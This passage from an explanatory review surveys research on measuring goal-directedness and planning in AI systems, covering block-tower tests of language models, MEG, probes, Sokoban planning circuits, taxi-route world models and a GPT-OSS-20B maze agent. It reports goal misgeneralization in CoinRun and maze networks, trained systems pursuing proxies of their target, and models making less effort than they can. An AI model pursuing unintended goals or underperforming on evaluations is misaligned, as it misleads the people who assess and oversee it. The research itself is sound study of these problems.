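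A second task gave the heights and asked the model to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. A third also required it to build the towers. In that task, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and a passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the model. The fourth task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since superseded all eight. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was too small to be certain. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they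 also had to work out which towers to build.

Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but then built a poor pair of towers anyway. To test whether long conversations explained the worse performance, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause.

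The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test closer to the ordinary idea of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouraging prompt, it fell well short of its estimated best.

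The estimate of ability is the weakest part of the method, because it also comes from behaviour. If a model makes little effort in the separate skill tests, its ability will look lower than it is and its GD will be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. The drop in measuring fits this assumption, but doesn't show that the models did their best on the short tasks. GD also covers only the goal stated in the prompt, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks a goal. Developers may have trained it to give brief answers, and stopping after one measurement could serve that goal.

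### Mazes without cheese, and other hard cases

Rajcic and Søgaard, who conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, raise several technical objections to these methods. They first imagine the mouse's maze without cheese. No route is then better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as following the best strategy. They next replace the mouse with a stone that can't move, and finally replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes.

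MEG is 0 in all three cases. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, which covers the missing cheese. The stone has only one option, and ln 1 is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices change its path, and whether they "affect" the goal depends on how we describe the situation. But the formula still gives 0, because if every path has the same utility, p(a) is the same for every option whatever β is, and the hypothesis predicts no better than chance. The score could rise above 0 only if the goal included something that differed between the paths, such as reaching the black hole sooner.

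Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in a maze without cheese, so technically every behaviour there is equally goal-directed. This would matter if we divided each score by its maximum. Read as an amount of evidence, 0 is correct, because nothing the mouse does in that maze can help us tell whether it wants cheese. The mouse may still be searching for cheese, like the salmon whose stream has dried up, and we can find out by testing it in a maze that contains some. The formula of Everitt and colleagues gives 0/0 in these cases, and so no score, because random behaviour does as well as the best possible behaviour.

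Their objection about the grain of a goal, a version of the problem of too many goals, is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or relief from hunger. In a maze with cheddar at one end and nothing at the other, a mouse that always finds the cheddar scores 0.69 for each of the first three goals. If we then put brie at the empty end and the mouse still always chooses the cheddar, it scores 0.69 for wanting cheddar but 0 for wanting any cheese, since both ends would satisfy that goal equally well. The measure can therefore separate two goals, given a test in which they lead to different choices. But a goal can always be described more finely, such as wanting cheddar before noon, and no finite series of tests will rule out every finer description.

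MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate steps, its score for those steps is at least as high as its score for the outcome, provided each score uses the best-fitting utility function. If the mouse can relieve its hunger only by eating the cheese, it will score at least as high for eating the cheese as for relieving its hunger. This makes distant goals easier to detect, because they leave evidence nearer the present, but it also means that we can't tell from the higher score which of the two the mouse ultimately wants.

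Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze. Each can smell the cheese and watch the other, and they may be competing for it. If one mouse sees the other moving away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy, and MEG cannot represent this circular dependence. Methods from game theory can break such problems into smaller ones, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

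This objection is strongest when the agents keep adapting to each other. If the second mouse always follows the same rule, we can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate the score as before, but the score then applies only to a mouse facing that rival. None of the measures described here deals with two agents that are both learning.

### Reading goal-directedness from a network's activity

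*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on an AI safety forum, notes that a program might find its way through a maze by searching the paths or by following rules of thumb. Two such programs may behave identically in every maze tested but differently in a new one, which is a reason to examine how they work internally.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with a definition based on how a policy might have arisen. Someone could pick a policy at random, or could pick a reward at random and then find a policy that is nearly the best at earning it. The goal-directedness of a policy is

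G = P(policy | random reward)/P(policy | random choice)

A policy that suits many different rewards gets a high ratio. In another version, the rewards are sparse, meaning that only a few situations or moves are rewarded, so success usually requires planning further ahead. There are too many possible rewards to calculate the ratio directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each source. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, the ratio G is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a G of 9.

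One attempt to measure goal-directedness used 10,000 small random decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue to whether a policy was goal-directed was whether it kept the system in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. This makes sense because staying in one state forever is the best policy only if no other state is worth going to.

Xu and Rivera then applied the idea to Meta's language model Llama-2-7B by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. They further trained versions of the model on school mathematics problems. In one version, every token (a word or word fragment) in the text contributed to the training signal, and in another only one random token did. The probe learned to distinguish these two versions by their internal activity. When they tested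 the probe on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, it still ranked those trained on one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all of them.

The probe detected something that carried over to new material. But it learned to detect a difference in training, and Xu and Rivera have no independent evidence that the sparsely trained models were more goal-directed. Sparse rewards in a maze favour looking ahead because the program has to act many times before it gets a reward. A model that learns from one random word fragment in each text doesn't face that problem. A better test would be whether the probe's ratings predict how the models behave on tasks like the block towers.

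Rajcic and Søgaard probed networks' weights, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no common pattern. The result is weak evidence against probes in general, because these probes read the weights rather than the activity, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the limitations of their classifiers may explain the failure. The experiment also tested whether a probe could tell two tasks apart, whereas Xu and Rivera wanted to measure how goal-directed a model was.

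### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Knowing exactly how a system behaves in one setting may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved how much an observer can infer. They assume that an AI chooses whatever its internal model predicts will do best, and that this model is correct about the effects of the AI's decisions in the setting where it was observed. At first they also assume that the observer knows the AI's goal.

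Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A cures 40 per cent of patients and B cures 60 per cent, so the AI chooses B. The AI will next treat patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. In the original data, 40 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, but the data don't show how the others would have responded to treatment if theirs had been good too. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that exactly fit everything the observer has seen but make different predictions about the new patients.

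| Patients and model | Cured by A | Cured by B | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer knows the AI's goal and has complete data about its past behaviour, but can't predict whether it will choose A or B. The data show only that, according to the AI's model, B's advantage over A for the new patients lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, so either could be better.

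The AI's choice is easier to predict when the new condition was already common. Suppose that 90 per cent of the original patients had good blood pressure, and that B cured 80 per cent of those patients and A cured 20 per cent. Even if, after taking the second drug, the other patients were all cured by A and none by B, B would cure 72 per cent of all patients and A only 28 per cent, so the AI would choose B. Watching the AI in several settings also narrows the range of choices it might make. If the observer knows only that some part of the situation will change, but not how, the past data can't rule out any choice.

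Prediction is even harder when the observer doesn't know the goal. Developers might train the AI to improve a measurement that indicates health, while the AI pursues something that is only correlated with that measurement. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can infer nothing about the AI's choices in a new setting without an assumption about how closely the two are related. They then assume that whenever the measurement indicates health, the AI's own target also does so at least 90 per cent of the time. Under this assumption, B's advantage for the patients on the second drug, according to the AI's own target, could be anywhere from −64 to +82 points.

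An experimenter could learn more than this observer by giving the AI simulated patients who take both drugs. If the AI chose A, the experimenter could rule out the first model, provided the AI was still trying to cure as many patients as possible.

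## Do trained neural networks find another way, and do they plan it?

After training ends, a neural network can take the same test thousands of times without learning from it or getting tired. Experimenters can also read and change any number inside it. They can therefore block the network's usual route, as they would an animal's, and then look inside the network for any process that computed the new one.

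### Detours in a simulated arena

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated arena in which a program, or a child at a keyboard, steers a small animal towards food. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to recreate tests from animal research. In a 2019 competition, developers knew which objects might appear but had not seen the tests. The organisers' website, Animal-AI Olympics, lists 36 tests that required a detour round an object. The best program passed 12 of these, and the top ten teams had an average pass rate of 12 per cent.

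*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The programs did about as well as the children at basic navigation but significantly worse at detours. They could evidently recognise food and move towards it, so poor steering doesn't explain why they failed to go round obstacles.

In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested a newer program, Dreamer-v3, which builds an internal model of its surroundings as it learns. They let it practise one variant of every task, an advantage the 2019 entrants did not have, but it would still have come only 25th out of 64. It did better than random movement on four of the ten groups of tasks, but not on the group with static obstacles, which contains most of the detour tests.

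Voudouris and colleagues also wrote a simple rule by hand, under which an agent heads for any food it detects and, if it gets stuck, moves forwards while turning left or right at random until it is free. This is close to what James's frog did under the jar. The rule would have come 27th, so Dreamer-v3's internal model gave it little advantage over a rule with no model. Voudouris and colleagues think more training or a better sequence of lessons could improve Dreamer-v3's score.

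In another group of tasks, the lights go out at intervals, so a program has to keep track of things it can't see. The hand-written rule did well here too, possibly because it detects objects with simulated rays that don't need light. If so, its score reflects its sensors rather than its memory.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Street navigation allows a more exact test, because researchers can compare a network's routes with the real map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the pick-up and drop-off points of New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next direction without showing them the map.

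Vafa and colleagues trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random wandering. For new pairs of start and destination, between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the shortest-route network were the shortest. Almost every direction the networks predicted was a legal turn. A probe could identify the current intersection from their internal activity more than 90 per cent of the time.

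However, legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no information about the board will still make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Their stricter test compares different routes to the same place. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different streets, and have the same destination, can take the same routes from there, so a network with an accurate map should allow the same continuations after either route. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the wandering network scored 0.50.

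Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the networks' routes. They kept the real intersections and took 6,400 routes from a network, adding a false street only when no real one fitted. They also limited how many streets could leave an intersection and how long a street could be. The map from the wandering network contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors alone might also produce a bad map, so they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real street plan. The map from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

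Finally, they forced the networks to take detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's direction with a random legal one that still left some way to reach the destination. When that chance was 1 per cent, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When it was 10 per cent, the share fell to 8 per cent.

A rough calculation shows how badly it coped. Its training routes averaged about 38 directions, and the chance of at least one detour in 38 steps is

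1 − 0.99³⁸ = 0.32

About a third of the routes would therefore have had a detour, and about a third failed. If the test routes were of similar length, a single unexpected turn was usually enough to cause a failure. A driver with a street map would have found another way from the next corner.

The wandering network was far more persistent, with 97 per cent of its routes still valid when Vafa and colleagues replaced half of its directions. It was much larger than the shortest-route network and had learned from 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million. But size and practice are probably not the main reason. The network trained on imitation traffic was just as large and had learned from 31 million routes, yet a 1 per cent chance of detours cut its valid routes to 52 per cent. A more likely reason is that random wandering includes the odd turns that a detour produces, which efficient routes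 leave out.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in networks trained on the board game Othello. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, a network trained on championship games failed immediately, while one trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly.

The wandering network recovered from detours even though its implied map was incoherent. It could distinguish different places almost perfectly, which may be most of what rerouting requires. This recovery is evidence that the network tracked its position, but not that it had anything like a street plan. The shortest-route network does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues either, because the theorem concerns agents that succeed at far more complicated goals than reaching one destination.

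### The coin and the cheese

A network can also be good at finding new routes while heading for something its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to play CoinRun, a game in which a figure avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. They trained another network to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner. Each level had a new layout, so a memorised sequence of moves would not have worked. Both networks learned to reach the reward by whatever route the level allowed, and an onlooker would naturally have concluded that one was pursuing the coin and the other the cheese.

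When Langosco and colleagues then moved the rewards, the figure still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The mouse went to the empty corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a network's skills carry over to a new situation but serve a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. Blocking paths would not have revealed the error while the coin was in its usual place, because every route to the coin was also a route to the end of the level.

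Moving the coin ruled out one goal, but the figure might still have been heading for the wall at the end, or simply to the right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall with one the figure could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

Another part of the same system, the critic, suggested a different goal. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the actor, which chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest when the figure was next to the end wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to it. An experimenter who inferred the goal from the critic would have expected the figure to stop at the wall.

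In another version of the maze, the mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal, so no one could have predicted from its success in training which it would choose.

Moving a reward can also have mixed results. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the mouse networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area in the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to the top-right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. It may therefore be a mistake to ask which was "the" goal, since either could control the mouse's path depending on the maze.

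More varied training makes the error less common. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later went to coins wherever they were placed. The mouse was harder to correct, and kept favouring the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the mouse's maze to test a training method meant to prevent such errors.

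Langosco and colleagues also tested whether a numerical measure could distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. For each path through a small grid, they compared the hypothesis that a program was heading for a particular square with the hypothesis that it was following an arbitrary rule. The measure gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed both to a program that found the goal wherever it was and to one that went to the goal's old position. It gave 0.07 to a program that had memorised a single path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The measure therefore identified the program that went to the old position as goal-directed, even though its goal was wrong.

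### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

The mouse might have worked out its whole route at the start, or it might have chosen each turn when it got there. Studies of neural networks trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban have gone furthest in answering this sort of question. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. Pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible, so looking ahead helps a great deal.

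In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that plays Sokoban very well. They used model-free training, which means they didn't give it a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead. The trained network might still use model-based control. It solves more puzzles if it has extra time before its first move, which suggests planning but could have another explanation.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that such a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their network's memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates all of them three times before each move.

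They trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never). For each answer, the probe multiplies the square's 32 numbers by a separate set of 32 weights and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. A probe this simple can compute little by itself, and probes that saw only the board did far worse, so the network's memory must have contained information about its future moves in an easily readable form.

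When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from the boxes to the targets. Often several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the player stand still for five steps, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did. The network also formed plans in puzzles where walls appeared and disappeared, which is close to a detour test. However, Bush and colleagues present these cases as examples, not as success rates.

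### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that a network contains but doesn't use, just as a driver can read a car's speed from a needle that doesn't control it. The probe for the taxi network found the current intersection more than nine times out of ten, even though that network could not find its way after a detour. To show that the arrows guide the Sokoban player, an experimenter has to change them and see whether the player goes somewhere else.

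Bush and colleagues did this in puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the player normally takes the short one. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, and w is the probe's list of weights for some answer, they replaced g with

g′ = g + w

This makes the probe more likely to give that answer. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. In 200 puzzles the routes were ways for the player to walk, and in another 200 they were ways to push a box. They counted an intervention as successful only if the player solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of about the same size. The table gives the success rates.

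| Layer changed | Long walk, probe's weights | Long walk, random numbers | Long push, probe's weights | Long push, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box results in the third layer are more convincing than the walking results, although the walking results look the most impressive. Random numbers almost never had the same effect in the box tests. In the walking tests their effect varied widely, and some sent the player the long way quite often, so merely disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the player avoid it.

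Requiring the player to solve the puzzle helps rule out damage to the network, which could also stop the player from taking the short route but would make it unlikely to finish. Here the rest of the player's behaviour adapted to the new route, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes decoded a new plan that matched what the player did. This is much stronger evidence of planning than a probe's accuracy alone.

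They also followed the network through its training and found that the probes began to read its plans reliably at about the same stage as it began to benefit from extra time before moving. We would expect this if the network uses the time to improve its plan, though the two abilities could develop together without one depending on the other.

### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network, trained separately on a slightly larger board. They wanted to find the plan without using a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square. They inspected all 96 by hand and identified 59 as "path channels". For example, a high number on a square in one of these might mean that the player will push a box on that square to the right.

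They first erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, letting the network recalculate those channels from its current input. This reduced the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

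Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the channels to try to make the player act differently. Changing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for an intervention that used a probe. For the channels that represent the player's own path, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They think the probes scored lower because a probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict the next moves, including channels that vary with the plan but have no effect on it.

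The highest intervention score, 99.7 per cent, is weak evidence of planning because it came from channels that hold only the player's next action. Changing those channels alters the player's move whether or not the network has a plan. Bush and colleagues' intervention is more informative about planning because it affected squares several steps ahead and redirected the player over a whole puzzle.

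After locating the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights that build it. The network updates each square from its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. If the "push right" channel is active on one square, these weights activate it on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other weights extend the path backwards from the target in the same way, or turn a corner when the way ahead is blocked. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. If two good routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights through which a downward route suppresses a rightward one, both routes remained active.

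Taufeeque and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the network's weights. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards. If its weights build a path by passing activity from square to square, strengthening them should let it build longer paths. After the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.4, the network solved a puzzle on a forty-by-forty board.

The weights that extend a path represent what a move does to a position, so they are part of an internal model, even though the training was model-free. The network also uses this model to choose its moves, which the theorems about general agents cannot show. But the network's design probably made such a model easier to learn, because its memory already had the shape of the board and it updated that memory several times before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a different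 design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether networks in general can learn to plan in any environment. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* also reports implicit planning in model-free networks, tested on foraging and analysed with methods from neuroscience.

The mechanism is similar to the scanning rule that might explain *Portia*'s detours. Activity spreads backwards from the target and retreats from a wall, much as the spider's gaze would move outwards from the prey and turn back at a gap. The network plans by applying a simple rule many times before it moves, so it can be described both as planning and as following a simple rule. Whether *Portia* does something comparable depends on whether it also gives up the start of a route when a later part turns out to be blocked.

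Taufeeque and colleagues also conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They compare the activity in the path channels to a set of values, with targets encouraging a move and obstacles discouraging it. However, these values don't match the reward used in training. The network lost 0.1 points for each step, so a longer path should have had a lower value, but the activity doesn't reflect a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a shorter path meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. A network can therefore reliably save steps without any internal state that represents saving them.

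The network has channels that represent where the targets are, and its plans extend backwards from those targets. These channels are good candidates for a goal representation, but they don't show what the network treats as a target. In ordinary Sokoban puzzles, the squares that look like targets are always the ones that earn the reward, just as the yellow line always earned it for the mouse. An experimenter could give some squares the target's colour and others its shape, then see which ones the plans extend from.

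## Do language-model agents meet the two criteria?

A language model produces text one token at a time. It becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it, carries out the action it writes in reply, and then describes the new situation. Anyone can give a language-model agent a goal by typing it, whereas the maze mouse and the Sokoban player could do only the task they had trained on. Raghu Arghal and colleagues tested one such agent for both criteria in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

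### A maze written as text

The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. Each maze was a square grid of symbols, with # for a wall, A for the agent and G for the goal. The prompt included a key to the symbols and an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible. At every turn, the model received the whole maze, reasoned in writing, and answered with up, down, left or right.

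The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and six densities of wall, from open floor to a maze with no loops. The agent ran ten times through each of ten mazes for every combination of size and density, making 3,000 runs in all. A run failed if the agent had not reached the goal within one and a half times the minimum number of steps. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route to the goal.

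The agent moved correctly 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest mazes and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Walls lowered its accuracy more than size did, from 100 per cent on open floor to 66.6 per cent in mazes without loops. That is still far better than chance, because only one of the four moves is correct at any point in such a maze.

Arghal and colleagues then rotated the mazes by 90 degrees, reflected them, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance. Unlike the maze mouse, GPT-OSS-20B evidently wasn't heading for a favourite corner, since a strong preference for one corner would probably have shown up in 300 pairs of mazes.

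These experiments test plasticity more than persistence. Vafa and colleagues forced their taxi networks off route, but nobody did this to the agent. Doing so would have been a mild test of persistence, because the model gets a complete new picture of the maze at every turn. If someone moved the agent two squares to the left, it would face the same maze from a different start.

### A key that opens nothing

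In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent first had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs, so it could go somewhere other than the goal when it had to.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In a third set of mazes, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up this key 67.3 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent). We can't tell how much of the 67.3 per cent was due to the key without knowing how often the agent took the same route when there was no key.

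Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys open doors even when the maze had no door. The key affected the agent's path but did not replace its goal, since the agent still reached G in 98.9 per cent of runs in the mazes with a useless key and no door.

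### The map inside the model

To look for an internal model, the researchers trained probes on the network's activity just before it began to reason. A probe took this activity and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was on that square. By running the probe on every square, they could draw the whole maze as the probe decoded it.

The best probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. It found the right area for the agent and the goal, but often gave several neighbouring squares the same label. When the researchers took only the most likely square for the agent and for the goal, that square was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest mazes. The probe was worse at finding walls.

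This is weaker evidence than simpler probes gave for the Sokoban network. Here, a simple probe identified only 39.1 per cent of squares. The better probe was a small neural network, so it may have partly assembled the map itself. The maze was also in the model's prompt, so it is unsurprising that the model held some information about it. Because the maze was always visible, the experiment could not test whether the map would still guide the agent once the maze was out of sight, as the desert ant's home vector does.

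It could, however, test whether the agent, like a displaced ant, acts on its map even when the map is wrong. If so, an agent that misplaces the goal should make moves that are wrong in the real maze but right on its own map. The researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map, and on average 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves matched them. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. They concluded that many of the agent's failures come from a faulty picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also tried to separate ability from goal-directedness, by testing a model's skills one at a time.

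Their published averages also make it possible to calculate, approximately, how 1,000 moves would divide between the real maze and the decoded map.

| Size of maze | Right on both | Right only in the real maze | Right only on the decoded map | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 888 | 85 | 13 | 14 |
| 11 by 11 | 655 | 186 | 118 | 41 |
| 15 by 15 | 657 | 130 | 128 | 85 |

Most moves are correct in both the real maze and the map that the probe decodes, so we can't use them to determine which one the agent was following. Where the two disagree, the real maze explains more moves than the decoded map in small mazes and about as many in large ones. If the agent acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the real maze does, but it didn't at any of the five maze sizes.

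Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. But any move is more likely to fit at least one of several positions than a single one, so this result needs a comparison with the same number of nearby squares chosen at random. The 57.9 per cent also needs a baseline, because on open ground with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are correct and a blind guess would be right half the time.

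### Planning several moves or words ahead

A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. Using the model's activity from before it reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time (chance is 25 per cent) and all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time (chance is about 0.1 per cent). Using activity from after the model had reasoned, first-move accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent, but accuracy on sequences of five or more moves fell. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the wider maze towards representing the next move.

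Random guessing is an easy standard to beat. A probe that could decode only that the goal lay far to the right could predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct, even if the model had no plan. The researchers did check for a different problem, that the probe might be solving the maze itself. If so, a larger probe should have done better, but the largest one did not consistently do so.

The low scores for long sequences may also reflect the probe's limits more than the model's. By the end of its reasoning, the model is almost certain of its next move, yet the probe still got that move wrong a third of the time. The model might also have worked out a route in its written reasoning and reread it when needed, without holding the whole route in the activity that the probe examined.

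Other evidence of planning comes from ordinary text. Someone writing a rhyming couplet may choose the last word of the second line first, then find words that lead up to it. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies, including Jack Lindsey and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), as evidence that language models also select later output before they produce the words in between. Producing one token at a time therefore doesn't rule out looking further ahead. By the standard that Bush and colleagues applied to Sokoban, an early choice of word is part of a plan only if it influences the words that lead up to it. A model that can plan a sentence may also be unable to plan a walk through a maze, where it has to predict the effects of its moves on something other than text.

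### Swapping one maze for another

To test whether the decoded map causes the agent's moves, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity in one situation with its activity in another. They used pairs of 7 by 7 mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was correct in both. Without patching, the model moved correctly in each maze. The researchers then ran it on one maze while overwriting some of its activity with that from the other. If the overwritten part contained the information the model was using, the model should have made the move that suited the other maze.

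The researchers overwrote the activity in one layer of the network at a time, trying three different layers. In each layer, they tried overwriting the activity for the whole maze, for the altered squares alone, at the end of the prompt, and at the end of the reasoning. None of the 456 attempts changed the agent's move. The move did change when they overwrote every layer at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it answered.

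Neither result settles what the map does. Overwriting every layer where the model reads the maze is almost the same as showing it the other maze, and overwriting every layer just before the answer is almost the same as giving it the other answer. The failures are ambiguous too. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread over many layers, so the unchanged layers could make up for the changed one. But the probe may instead have been picking up a by-product that the model doesn't use.

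In the Sokoban experiments, by contrast, changing the network's activity for a few squares sent the player along a different route. Similar evidence exists for networks whose memory isn't laid out like a board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a GPT model trained on Othello moves had a representation of the board that affected its predictions. Nobody has yet found a comparably small change that redirects GPT-OSS-20B, so its decoded map is only known to be correlated with its moves.

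### When part of the maze is hidden

The researchers had first tried mazes in which the agent could see only nearby squares, with walls blocking its view. Squares stayed visible once seen, and the model also received a record of its earlier moves. GPT-OSS-20B doubled back for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already discovered. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then one of the strongest models, did not walk into walls but made the other mistakes. Both models reasoned mainly about the next step from their current position and hardly ever about where they had been.

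These were early trials, and Arghal and colleagues do not give failure rates. They showed the model the whole maze in their main experiments because they could not otherwise separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. That makes their main results easier to interpret but narrows what they apply to. They studied one small model, set to a low level of reasoning because it often failed to finish thinking about large mazes at higher levels. Other researchers can use the same methods on any model whose activity they can inspect, but they have no reason to expect the same percentages. The results from hidden mazes may also not hold for newer models, which have become much better at unfamiliar games.

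### Games without instructions

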